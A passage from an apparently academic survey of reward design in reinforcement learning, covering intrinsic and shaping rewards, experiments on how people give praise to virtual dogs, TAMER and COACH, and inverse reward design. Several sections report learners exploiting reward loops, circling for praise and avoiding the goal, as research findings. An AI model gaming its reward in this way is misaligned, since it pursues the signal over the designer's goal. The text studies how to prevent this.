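These are averages over 200,000 steps, so the bird with the designer's own goal as its reward ate about two worms in total. Among the birds with the faulty model, the one that did best had a reward that weighted variety almost seven times as heavily as worms. The bonus got the bird to move on to the next corridor, even though its model was still faulty.

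Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that a potential-based reward could not have done this. The bird already follows the best policy according to its model, and adding a potential leaves that policy unchanged. This guarantee makes such cues safe, but it also prevents them from helping a learner when the plan its model ranks best is a bad one.

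The advantage depends on the learner's limitations. In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a certain number of steps ahead. The bonus helped at intermediate planning depths, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have. With eight or more steps, the bird could always plan its way to the worm, and the bonus made no difference. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, a learner without limitations gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal.

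In a third experiment, the best reward found was a proximity cue. The task was to swing up a two-jointed arm, with a motor at only one joint, until its tip crossed a line. The designer wanted this to take as few steps as possible. The reward was about −0.1 + h per step, where h is the height of the tip on a scale from −1 to 1 and the line is at 0.5. This reward is not potential-based, and there was no discounting, so a learner that could keep the tip at an average height above 0.1 without crossing the line would collect unlimited reward. Yet over the 50 attempts that counted, learners with this reward needed fewer steps than learners with the designer's own reward, at all but the coarsest setting of their value estimates.

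The size of such a reward can matter a lot. In one experiment in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, a simulated animal scored a point whenever it had just eaten and nothing for drinking, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. Among 3,240 reward functions, every one that beat the best reward based on eating alone also penalised thirst. The best penalty was only 0.04 per step, with rewards ranging from −1 to 1. With much larger penalties, the animal was so busy drinking that it seldom ate.

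A reward can even be useful long before the goal is attainable. Singh, Lewis and colleagues put a learner in a grid with two boxes that contained no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best reward gave a smaller penalty for opening a box (−0.01) than for doing nothing (−0.05). By the time food appeared, the learner had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them.

All this makes it harder to infer a designer's goal from a reward. The bird's designer cared only about worms and was hiding nothing, but somebody who saw only the reward would conclude that the designer cared mostly about variety and a little about worms. To infer the goal correctly, an observer would also have to know what the bird couldn't remember.

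### Taking the bonus back

Designers who want the best policy to stay the same usually reduce the weight of the curiosity bonus until the unwanted behaviour disappears. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), by Chen and colleagues, automates this adjustment. According to Forbes and colleagues, the method raises the weight in environments that need a lot of exploration and lowers it where curiosity is less useful. They object that it needs extra networks and settings and doesn't guarantee in general that the best policy stays the same.

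Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, get a guarantee by letting the learner collect bonuses during an episode and taking them back on the last step. Suppose a learner gets a bonus of 1 on each of the first three steps of a four-step episode, and γ = 0.9. Discounted to the start, the bonuses are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so the deduction on the fourth step must be 2.71/0.9³, or about 3.72, to cancel them. The deduction grows by a factor of 1/γ with each step of delay, so the learner can't reduce its discounted value by ending the episode later.

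The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the learner's later actions. Visit counts and prediction errors meet this condition, but most rewards for *empowerment* don't. Empowerment measures how much the learner's actions influence its future.

In two small grid environments, DoorKey and Cliff Walking, the correction kept learners from settling on a worse policy, and it sometimes sped up training. Long episodes could be harder. If γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 leads to a deduction of about 23,000 when the episode ends 1,000 steps later, and a learner may struggle to connect such a large penalty to something it did so long before. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) also describes a second version of the method that first subtracts an estimate of the average bonus from each bonus, which should keep the final deduction smaller.

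Like any other safe cue, the corrected bonuses give a learner no reason to explore if it has no other reward. A learner that plays Super Mario Bros. without the score must therefore keep its bonuses to have a reason to explore.

Another approach defines a potential on what the learner knows. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, the state includes the learner's beliefs about how its environment works, so learning something moves it to a new state. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell use this framework in *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) to treat intrinsic motivation and reward shaping together. The shaping reward keeps its usual form, γΦ(b′) − Φ(b), with beliefs b and b′ in place of physical states.

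In the corridor with 16 possible hiding places, for example, the potential could be minus the entropy of the learner's belief about where the prize is. With γ = 0.9, an answer that reduces the entropy from 4 bits to 3 gives a reward of 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3. Pressing the button of a television with known odds reveals nothing about the prize, so the entropy stays at 4 bits and the reward is 0.4. Pressing it for ever gives a discounted total of 4, the same as any other endless course of action, so the television no longer has an advantage, and a useful question gives a larger immediate reward.

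This works only if the learner has a sound belief on which to define the potential. The worm-eating bird did not keep track of where the worm could be. If it had, it would have known which corridors were empty and would have needed a bonus for variety much less.

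## How people give feedback, and how learners exploit it

In most of the examples so far, a designer wrote the cue as a formula before training began. Parents, dog owners and some people who train robots instead watch the learner and praise or scold it for what it has just done. Parents who give a child a sweet for using the toilet may mean it as a sign that this was right, and expect the child to take it that way. Psychologists have often assumed instead that such feedback works as an incentive, and that the child uses the toilet to get the sweet.

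In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) investigated whether people intend their feedback as communication or as reinforcement. They specified two kinds of learner mathematically and checked which kind people's feedback could teach.

### The maximiser and the sign-reader

A *maximiser* treats each piece of feedback f, a number between −1 and 1, as reward and picks the action with the highest Q-value.

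A *sign-reader* assumes that the teacher has a target policy π* in mind and tries to work out what it is. After a history h of states, actions and feedback, it uses Bayes' rule:

P(π* | h) ∝ ∏ P(f | s, a, π*) × P(π*).

This works like the search for the prize, with possible target policies in place of hiding places. P(π*) is the probability that π* is the target before any feedback, and P(f | s, a, π*) is the probability that a teacher with that target gives feedback f to action a in state s. The sign-reader then takes the action most likely to be right.

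In Ho and colleagues' version, feedback of f multiplies the odds that the last action was correct by e^(2f). Praise worth 0.5 multiplies them by about 2.7, a treat worth 1 by about 7.4, and silence leaves them unchanged. Suppose a sign-reader in the corridor has no idea which way to go from cell 2. It steps right, hears praise, and becomes 73% sure that right is correct there. A second round of praise for the same step makes it 88% sure. Going back for more praise would only make it more confident, whereas a maximiser gains another half a point each time.

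When the task is a single choice, such as which lever to press, a learner who reads feedback as signs and one who treats it as incentives end up doing the same thing. They behave differently when they can return to an earlier state and repeat a praised step, because only the second learner exploits positive reward cycles. A teacher who offers incentives has to remove these cycles, either by praising intermediate steps less or by punishing steps back more, while a teacher who gives signs can leave them in place. Ho and colleagues therefore looked for such cycles in people's feedback.

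Finding exploitable cycles in people's feedback doesn't prove that they mean it as signs, because they may have intended an incentive and designed it badly. Randløv and Alstrøm understood reinforcement learning and still designed a reward that their bicycle could collect by riding in circles. It would be stronger evidence if people left a cycle in place after watching a learner exploit it.

### Dogs in a garden

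The experiments used a garden of three by three tiles. A virtual dog was supposed to walk four steps from the bottom-left corner, up the left side and along the top, to a house in the top-right corner. The other four tiles were flowerbeds, which it was supposed to avoid. Ho and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and had them respond to each step with a slider. The slider ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to a few treats (1).

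In Experiment 1a, 39 participants each watched 24 dogs take a single step, which covered every possible step on the grid. Thirty-six participants gave feedback that contained at least one positive reward cycle. Ho and colleagues counted a cycle that crossed the flowerbeds only if the participant thought a dog would like it overall. For example, they asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback, and 35 of the 39 said it would.

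One loop goes up, up, right, down, down and left, which takes the dog along the path, through the flowerbeds and back to the start. Four of the six steps are correct for the tile they start from, including the last, which leaves the flowerbeds. Someone who praised each correct step and scolded each wrong one would therefore give 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 point per lap. Participants gave 1.20 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.61.

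The slider mixed shocks and treats, which seem like incentives, with scolding and praise, which seem like messages. In Experiment 1b, 40 people used a scale with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit), and another 40 used one with only words, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. Cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group. So people used biscuits much as they used praise, but this alone doesn't show whether they meant both as messages or both as incentives.

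Many participants didn't give the step-by-step signs that the sign-reader expects. Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people from Experiment 1a by their patterns of feedback. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a permitted tile, even if the dog was walking away from the house. The remaining eight fell into several smaller groups. The exact split depends on the method. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of the same data, put 17 people in each of the two large groups and found only one person whose feedback looked like a sensible set of incentives.

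Only five of the 16 failed to mention the house when describing the task, so most of them knew where the dog was supposed to go. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the route, or assumed that it would recognise path tiles as a category. Their feedback is even easier to exploit, since a maximiser can walk back and forth on the path and get a reward for every step. It could also confuse a sign-reader that takes praise to mean "this is the right direction", because it can't learn which way to go from a tile where both directions earn equal praise.

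### Praise that fades

A teacher who praises a beginner generously may plan to stop once the beginner understands. Experiments 2a and 2b tested this with a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever the participants did. The participants didn't notice, and all 37 in Experiment 2a thought the dog was at least somewhat responsive to their feedback. Their ratings of its ability tracked its real performance very closely.

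In 2a, the dog behaved perfectly on days 6 and 7. On day 8 it walked the six-step loop, and participants gave it an average total of 0.67 points for the loop. Of the 37 participants, 24 gave a positive total. Praise for correct steps had fallen day by day but was still about 0.65 points per step.

Experiment 2b gave 41 people more time. Their dog behaved perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop on day 12. By then, praise for correct steps had fallen to about 0.43, and the feedback for the loop totaled 0.19 on average (confidence interval −0.17 to 0.55). Ho and colleagues point out that a teacher who wanted to remove the incentive could easily have made the total clearly negative, and that other loops may still have had a positive total. Still, 2b is weaker evidence than 2a that people use feedback as signs, because a careful teacher using incentives would also give less feedback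 as the learner improved.

### Teaching a learner that exploits the praise

In Experiment 3, the learners responded to feedback. Each participant taught one of six programs for ten game days of at most ten steps each. Two were sign-readers and four were maximisers. Two of the maximisers learned by trial and error, and the other two planned ahead using a map of the grid. The experiment had three versions, with 180 participants each. The dogs in 3a took a random step 20% of the time, and those in 3b never did. In 3c, the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without stepping on the white carpet.

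Ho and colleagues first used simulated teachers to check that the task was possible. One gave a large reward for reaching the house by the path and moderate punishments for entering the flowerbeds or walking backwards. All six programs learned the route from this teacher within the ten days. Another, which praised every correct step, succeeded mainly with the programs that read feedback as signs.

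The human teachers got similar results to the simulated one that praised every correct step. They taught all six programs to stay on the path, but in all three versions they were more successful at teaching the whole route to the sign-readers than to the maximisers. The maximisers often walked up and down the path collecting praise, without entering the house. In 3a, the maximisers that could plan ahead learned the route less well than the ones that relied on trial and error, apparently because they were better at finding these loops.

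People didn't cut their rewards when learners exploited them. In 3a, the average reward for the steps leading up to the house was practically the same for sign-readers and maximisers, and planning maximisers got slightly more than trial-and-error ones. In 3b, the maximisers got relatively larger rewards for steps close to the house. Praise declined over the ten days in all three versions, but no faster for the learners that exploited it.

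This persistence is the best evidence that people weren't thinking of their feedback as an incentive, but it isn't conclusive. Participants had at most 100 steps to work out what was going wrong, and nobody told them how their dog learned. Someone who did mean to offer an incentive could respond to a dog that stops short of the house by praising the last few steps more, which only increases the reward the dog gets from the loop.

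The setting may also exaggerate the problem. Ho and colleagues designed the grid to allow loops, and feedback was their programs' only reward. A real dog gets tired or may want to go indoors. With an effort penalty of more than 0.2 points per step, the average six-step loop in Experiment 1a would no longer have been worth walking. Participants also lost nothing by giving feedback, while a parent may run out of patience or sweets. Whether real parents create such loops, and whether their children exploit them, is an open question.

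Ho and colleagues suspect that children and dogs often take feedback as a sign, because both learn from people who intend it as one. They cite older experiments in which participants took praise well and criticism badly if they thought the teacher didn't know their ability. If they thought the teacher did know, the pattern reversed. The participants were evidently considering what the teacher believed, which a learner that only maximises reward doesn't need to do.

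### Signs or incentives for a short-sighted learner

Another possible explanation for the loops is that people do offer incentives, but for a learner that never looks ahead. If a teacher in the corridor gives 1 point for every step right, including the last one onto the prize, and nothing for steps left, shuttling back and forth from cell 4 beats finishing only if γ is above about 0.62. A maximiser with γ = 0 repeats whichever action earned the most praise in its present cell, which is almost exactly what a sign-reader does. A teacher who imagines a dog that doesn't look ahead may therefore give the same feedback as one who means it as a sign. The participants' answers about what dogs prefer don't settle this, because a dog can enjoy a series of treats without being able to plan for it.

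In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied how far ahead the learner looked. The learner was a dog on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end, and participants had to teach it to head for the door from every tile. The dog started next to the door and returned there whenever it went through, so participants first had to drive it away to train it on the other tiles. The analysis covered 749 participants, who each trained three dogs for up to 40 steps per dog.

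| Learner | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Maximiser, γ = 0 | 47–51% |
| Maximiser, γ = 0.1 | 47% |
| Maximiser, γ = 0.45 | 35–37% |
| Maximiser, γ = 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Sign-reader that adds up its feedback | 30–33% |
| Sign-reader that averages its feedback | 26–27% |

The ranges cover two versions of the display, one of which let participants preview how their feedback would affect the dog. The preview did not significantly change the success rate. An ideal teacher could have trained any of these dogs in about 11 steps on average, while people needed 21 to 25 when they succeeded.

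As in the garden, people did badly with a maximiser that looked far ahead. But here they did best with a fully short-sighted maximiser, and the sign-readers lost their advantage. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people assume they can predict the learner and steer it quickly.

The unusual task probably put the sign-readers at a disadvantage. To get the dog away from the door, the teacher has to praise steps in the wrong direction, which amounts to giving false signs, and later reverse that feedback. Suppose a step left earns 1 point at first and −1 later. The short-sighted maximiser gives 90% of the weight to its latest feedback, so its estimate for that step goes from 0.9 to −0.81. For either sign-reader, the two pieces of feedback cancel out, and it takes more punishment to reverse what it learned. Because the task requires false signs, the experiment can't show which learner people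 would find easier to teach with honest ones, though it does show that the results in the garden don't carry over to every task.

An earlier experiment gives better evidence that people use rewards to send messages. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to train Sophie, a simulated kitchen robot, to bake a cake. Participants could send rewards between −1 and 1 and attach them to particular objects. The instructions described these rewards as feedback, yet 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray that was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with it to deserve a reward. These participants seem to have meant "use this next", but Sophie's learning algorithm had no way to use that message.

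The participants also adapted to the learner. Many stopped attaching rewards to objects once they saw that it made no difference. They gave more rewards per action as training went on, and some explained in interviews that they had realised their feedback was helping. In Experiment 3, by contrast, people kept rewarding learners that exploited them. People may notice more easily that a signal has no effect than that it has the wrong effect.

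Sophie was a maximiser with γ = 0.75, and 17 of the 18 people still taught it to bake the cake. One possible reason is that many baking steps can't be repeated. Once the eggs are in the bowl, Sophie can't take them out and earn the same praise again.

### Ignoring future praise

Engineers can redesign a learner to suit the feedback people give. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, did this with TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). TAMER learns a model Ĥ(s, a) of how much reward the trainer would give for each action in each state, then picks the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone reasoned that a human trainer considers an action's long-term effects before praising it.

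TAMER ignores silence, because the trainer may have looked away or may already be satisfied. When actions come too quickly for a person to judge one by one, it spreads each reward over the learner's actions from a fraction of a second earlier, to allow for human reaction time.

Knox and Stone tested it on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb one. A cue based on distance would discourage the car from backing away from the goal, but a person who understands the problem can praise it for doing so. Over the first five attempts, the 19 trainers' cars did better than cars trained with a standard algorithm, but the best-tuned version of that algorithm then caught up. In Tetris, nine trainers got their programs to clear about 66 lines by the third game. Some automatic methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines,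 but only after thousands of games.

Knox and Stone later explained why looking ahead causes trouble. They observed that people give more positive than negative rewards. Almost 70% of the rewards from Sophie's trainers were positive, and most of the trainers favoured positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie behaved well. Such feedback usually contains a "positive circuit", a cycle of behaviour that the learner can repeat for net positive reward. If reaching the goal ends the episode, it also ends the rewards, so a learner that maximises long-term reward has a reason to avoid the goal.

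In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) noticed that earlier projects had all discounted future human rewards unusually heavily, which apparently no one had pointed out. Researchers rarely use a discount factor (γ) below 0.9 for rewards that a program calculates, but many of these projects used 0.7 or 0.75, and TAMER in effect uses 0. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of an immediate one.

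A short-sighted learner is safe, but it depends on the trainer almost everywhere. If the trainer has praised only the last step onto the prize, a learner with γ = 0 has learned what to do in cell 4 but nothing about what to do in cell 3. A learner that looks ahead could work backwards from the prize. Knox and Stone therefore looked for a way to make far-sighted learning safe, and found that letting the task continue after the goal is reached often helps.

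The corridor shows why. Suppose the learner goes straight back to cell 0 whenever it reaches the prize and carries on, and the teacher still gives 1 point for each step right. Walking to the prize repeatedly then earns a point on every step, while shuttling earns one only on every other step, so walking is better whatever the value of γ. In several of Knox and Stone's user studies, learners that looked ahead succeeded under this arrangement. But when a learner mainly updated its estimates for states near its current one, as it might have to in a large environment, the generally positive feedback caused problems again.

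Neither repair is enough when the trainer praises every step on the path, as the 16 people in the garden experiment did. If steps left earn as much praise as steps right, going back and forth earns as much as walking the path, even when the task never ends, and a short-sighted learner has no preference between the two directions.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

TAMER and the sign-reader both assume that a given action deserves the same feedback whoever does it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that this is false. Participants watched a virtual dog walk to a goal three times. On the first two walks, some dogs went straight through forbidden tiles, some took a detour that avoided the tiles but wasn't the shortest way, and some took the best route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour.

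People praised a step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and punished the same step when it didn't. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave the first step of the third walk an average of 9.8 if the dog had previously walked on the forbidden tiles, −18.3 if it had taken the detour, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the *advantage* of an action,

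A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which is how much better the action is than what the learner would be expected to do there under its present policy. Suppose that one action is worth 0.9 and the alternative 0.7. For a learner that picks each half the time, V is 0.8 and the better action has an advantage of 0.1. Once the learner picks it 90% of the time, the advantage is down to 0.02, and when it always does so, the advantage is zero. This would explain why praise fades as a learner improves, as it did in Experiments 2a and 2b.

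However, the formula doesn't fit all of their data. A dog that has always taken the detour and takes it again is doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is zero. Yet these dogs got the most negative feedback on average. People seem to want progress, and they mark a learner down for not improving.

MacGlashan and colleagues built the COACH algorithm (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. It uses feedback to change the policy directly. Praise makes the last action more likely and punishment makes it less likely, in proportion to the size of the feedback. If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage, the policy improves until no small change would make it better.

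One experiment compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot that had to learn five behaviours, such as following a pink ball. COACH learned each of them in under two minutes. TAMER learned three, but failed on the two that the trainer tried to build up from simpler parts, and it tended to forget what it had learned. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew how to use COACH well, so the experiment doesn't show how well COACH would work for an ordinary user.

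One of TAMER's failures occurred when the trainer's praise faded. The trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, then rewarded it for driving forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. TAMER had predicted a much larger reward, so it lowered its estimate for staying, and the robot drove forward. Under COACH, by contrast, any reward for an action makes that action more likely.

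If people gave exact advantages, even a maximiser would have little to exploit. This follows from the theorem on potential-based shaping, because the advantage of an action is its expected true reward plus γV(s′) − V(s), and that added term is a shaping reward with the learner's current values as the potential. As long as the teacher keeps judging by the same policy, the best way to collect this feedback is to do the task well. A dog that already knew the way to the house would get nothing for correct steps and a penalty for wrong ones, so it would lose points on every lap of the six-step loop. But the participants in Experiment 2a gave their well-trained dog 0.67 points for a lap.

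## Inferring what a designer meant from the reward they wrote

Unlike a teacher who gives feedback step by step, a designer who writes a reward in advance can't react when the learner goes wrong. The learner may later meet something the designer never thought of, like the hole in cell 3, where the beeper sounds as usual. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the learner treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interpret it based on the environment the designer wrote it for.

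"Inverse Reward Design" assumes that the better the behaviour a proxy reward produces in the training environment, as measured by the true reward, the more likely a designer is to write that proxy. The assumption covers only that environment, so the proxy may be badly wrong elsewhere.

### From a written reward to a probability

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe each walk by a list of *features*, φ, such as the number of steps and the number of holes entered. A reward is a list of weights w, one per feature, and a walk earns the weighted sum wᵀφ. The designer's proxy reward has weights w̃, and the true reward has weights w*, which the learner doesn't know.

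A learner that follows the proxy in the training environment produces certain average feature counts, φ(w̃). By the true reward, this behaviour is worth w*ᵀφ(w̃). A perfect designer would write the proxy for which this number is highest, and a fallible one writes better proxies more often:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*ᵀφ(w̃)).

The number β measures how reliable the designer is. At β = 0 every proxy is equally likely, and at a very high β the designer almost always finds the best one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the true reward has weights w:

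P(w* = w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β wᵀφ(w̃)) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the probability of w before the learner sees the proxy, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β wᵀφ(v)) over every proxy v the designer could have written. The proxy's weights affect the result only through the behaviour they produce in training.

The learner can't leave out Z(w), because it differs between candidate true rewards. A candidate that adds 100 points to every walk makes the designer's proxy look better, but it makes every other proxy look better by the same amount, so dividing by Z(w) cancels the bonus. Z(w) is hard to compute because each term requires the feature counts for another proxy, and finding these means solving the training environment again. With 20 weights that can each take ten values, there are 10²⁰ proxies. The probabilities also have to add up to 1 over all candidate true rewards, which requires a second constant.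 In the published NIPS 2017 reviews of the paper, one reviewer at first confused the two constants.

One shortcut is to sample only some of the proxies. Another is to replace the sum over proxies with a sum over possible walks. The learner then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had demonstrated the training behaviour β times, so the limits on recovering a reward from behaviour also apply to this second shortcut.

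### A hole on the short route

Suppose the training corridor has six cells and no hole. The designer writes a proximity cue that gives 1 point for each cell the learner moves toward the prize, takes away 1 point for each cell it moves away, and subtracts 0.1 for every step. There is no discounting, and the learner may stop at any time. The features are net progress, steps and holes, so the cue's weights are (1, −0.1, 0). The learner walks straight to the prize, so its feature counts are (5, 5, 0).

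To keep Z(w) small, suppose the designer could have written only one other cue, which rewards moving away and would have kept the learner in cell 0. Suppose also that the learner considers four possible true rewards, all equally likely at first. Three score progress and steps as the cue does but differ about holes. Each makes the training walk worth 4.5 points, so with β = 1 the designer would have written this cue with probability e^4.5/(e^4.5 + 1), or about 0.99. Under the fourth, the designer wants the learner to keep away from the prize, so the training walk is worth −5.5 points and the probability is only 0.004.

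The learner now enters a corridor with a hole in cell 3. It can climb out of the hole, perhaps with damage, or take a side passage that avoids the hole and makes the trip 11 steps long.

| Possible true reward | Probability | Through the hole | Side passage | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holes don't matter | 33.3% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 0 |
| A hole costs 10 | 33.3% | −5.5 | 3.9 | 0 |
| A hole is worth 10 | 33.3% | 14.5 | 3.9 | 0 |
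| Keep away from the prize | 0.1% | −5.5 | −6.1 | 0 |

A learner that takes the cue literally goes through the hole. So does one that averages over the four rewards, because the chance that holes are good offsets the chance that they are bad. To make the learner cautious, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it sample rewards according to their probabilities and choose the route whose lowest score in the sample is highest. If the sample contains the first three rewards, the lowest scores are −5.5 for the hole, 3.9 for the side passage and 0 for staying put, so the learner takes the side passage.

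If the unlikely fourth reward gets into the sample, the side passage has a lowest score of −6.1, and the learner stays where it is instead of taking the side passage. This happens about 1% of the time with ten draws and about 75% of the time with 1,000. It happens because the learner scores every route against doing nothing. If the learner instead scores each route against the training walk, the lowest scores with all four rewards in the sample are −10 for the hole, −0.6 for the side passage and −4.5 for staying put. It then takes the side passage whether or not the fourth reward is sampled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three such reference points in a preliminary test, and the training behaviour worked best.

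The learner also has to know that the training corridor had no hole. Suppose it wrongly believes that the hole and the side passage were there all along, and that the designer could also have written a cue that penalized holes. A designer who minded holes would then have been very unlikely to write this cue, so the learner's probability that a hole is worth −10 to the designer falls from 33% to less than 0.01%.

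### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a grid called Lavaland. The robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simplest version, the robot had a feature that counted lava cells. The count was always zero in training, so the proxy provided no information about the feature's weight. Some of the rewards in the robot's sample therefore penalised lava heavily, and the cautious robot went round it. In another version, two sensors measured the terrain, and their readings always agreed in training. On the test map, lava registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The robot couldn't tell which sensor's readings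 the designer cared about, so it went to a target that registered as one on both.

The harder versions had no feature for lava. Instead, each type of terrain produced a characteristic pattern of 50 numbers. The designer's reward was 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and a linear regression on 1,000 examples turned these values into weights on the 50 numbers. The examples included no lava, so the resulting reward gave it an arbitrary value. A robot that maximised this reward often drove into the lava, while the cautious robot mostly avoided it. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target.

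This is good evidence that the inference works when its assumption holds, but nobody tested the assumption. The experimenters fixed the proxies or drew them at random, and another NIPS reviewer asked for a test with a reward written by a real person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's caution would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, just as it avoids lava. They suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

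### Asking the designer

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of Alice, who is programming an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first reward penalises only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the assistant correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she thinks she has finished. But she forgot to penalise overnight flights, so the assistant later buys one because it is cheaper.

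Ordinary inverse reward design can't infer what Alice thinks of overnight flights, because her reward shows only that the $7 flight was the best one in training. In the active method, she chooses between two rewards that both ignore stops. One would select the $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but she prefers the daytime one, which shows that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight.

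The learner chooses the question whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the true reward, much as an infotactic searcher chooses its next step. Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on a flight-buying task and a navigation task, each with 20 features. After as few as five questions, choosing from small sets of rewards gave better results in new environments than choosing once from the full set. The designer can instead adjust the weight of one feature while the others stay fixed, which may be easier for a person.

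None of these questions would help with the hole or the lava. Mindermann and colleagues point out that if a feature never occurs in training, no answer about training behaviour can reveal its weight. They suggest letting the learner choose new environments to ask about. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines the questions with cautious planning, which at least protects the learner in situations the answers don't cover.

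### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, generalise this approach to nearly any kind of feedback. A person chooses an option c from a set of options, and each option stands for some behaviour ψ(c) by the robot. The person tends to choose options whose behaviour is good by the true reward r:

P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

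where the sum covers all the options c′ that the person had. Written rewards are one case among several.

| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | Behaviour the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two paths | The chosen path |
| Demonstration | Any path | The path shown |
| Off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Stopping here, or carrying on |
| Praise or punishment | Either one | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |
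| Written reward | Any proxy the designer might write | What the robot does in training under that proxy |

The options a person passed up also carry information. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so. Jeon, Milli and Dragan extend this to the choice between kinds of feedback. If a person switches the robot off instead of nudging it, the robot was probably doing something a nudge wouldn't have fixed. By the same logic, a designer who installs a beeper instead of announcing "cell 5" may not know where the prize is.

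The learner usually has to guess which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they haven't noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that they like flashy packaging.

Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of mistake a robot can make about which options a person had when giving a demonstration. They tested 24 cases of each kind, in grids with lava and a goal. The median loss of reward was zero for every kind, and for four of them the average loss was also small, at most 0.23 in either direction. The fifth kind had an average loss of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7. In these cases, the robot assumed the person had a better option that wasn't available, and left out some options that were. The person's choice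 could then be the worst of all the options the robot considered. For example, when someone picked the less bad of two long paths through lava, the robot inferred that they liked both long walks and lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which is more likely to include some worse than the one the person chose. For written rewards, however, a larger set makes Z(w) harder to compute.

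### How experts write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning write rewards for an hour each. The task was a version of Singh and colleagues' puzzle about a simulated animal that scores by eating but can't eat while thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The score alone would have worked as a reward with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants added their own guidance.

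When food and water were in adjacent corners of the grid, the best policy under 83% of the submitted rewards was the right one. When they were in opposite corners, this was true of only 47%. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for both. This ranks the states sensibly, but the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, because every step there earns 0.3 and the agent risks becoming thirsty on the way to the food. Most participants ranked states from good to bad in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

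Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design, since many of the rewards worked in some layouts and failed in others. They are partly right, because a learner could reasonably trust such a reward only in the layouts its author had tried. But the positions of food and water changed whenever a participant trained a new animal, so the learner would need a record of the layouts each participant saw. And 17% of the rewards failed even in the easier layouts.

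The learning algorithm also complicates this inference. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues also ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a Q-learner did with them, and the rankings for discount factors of γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07.

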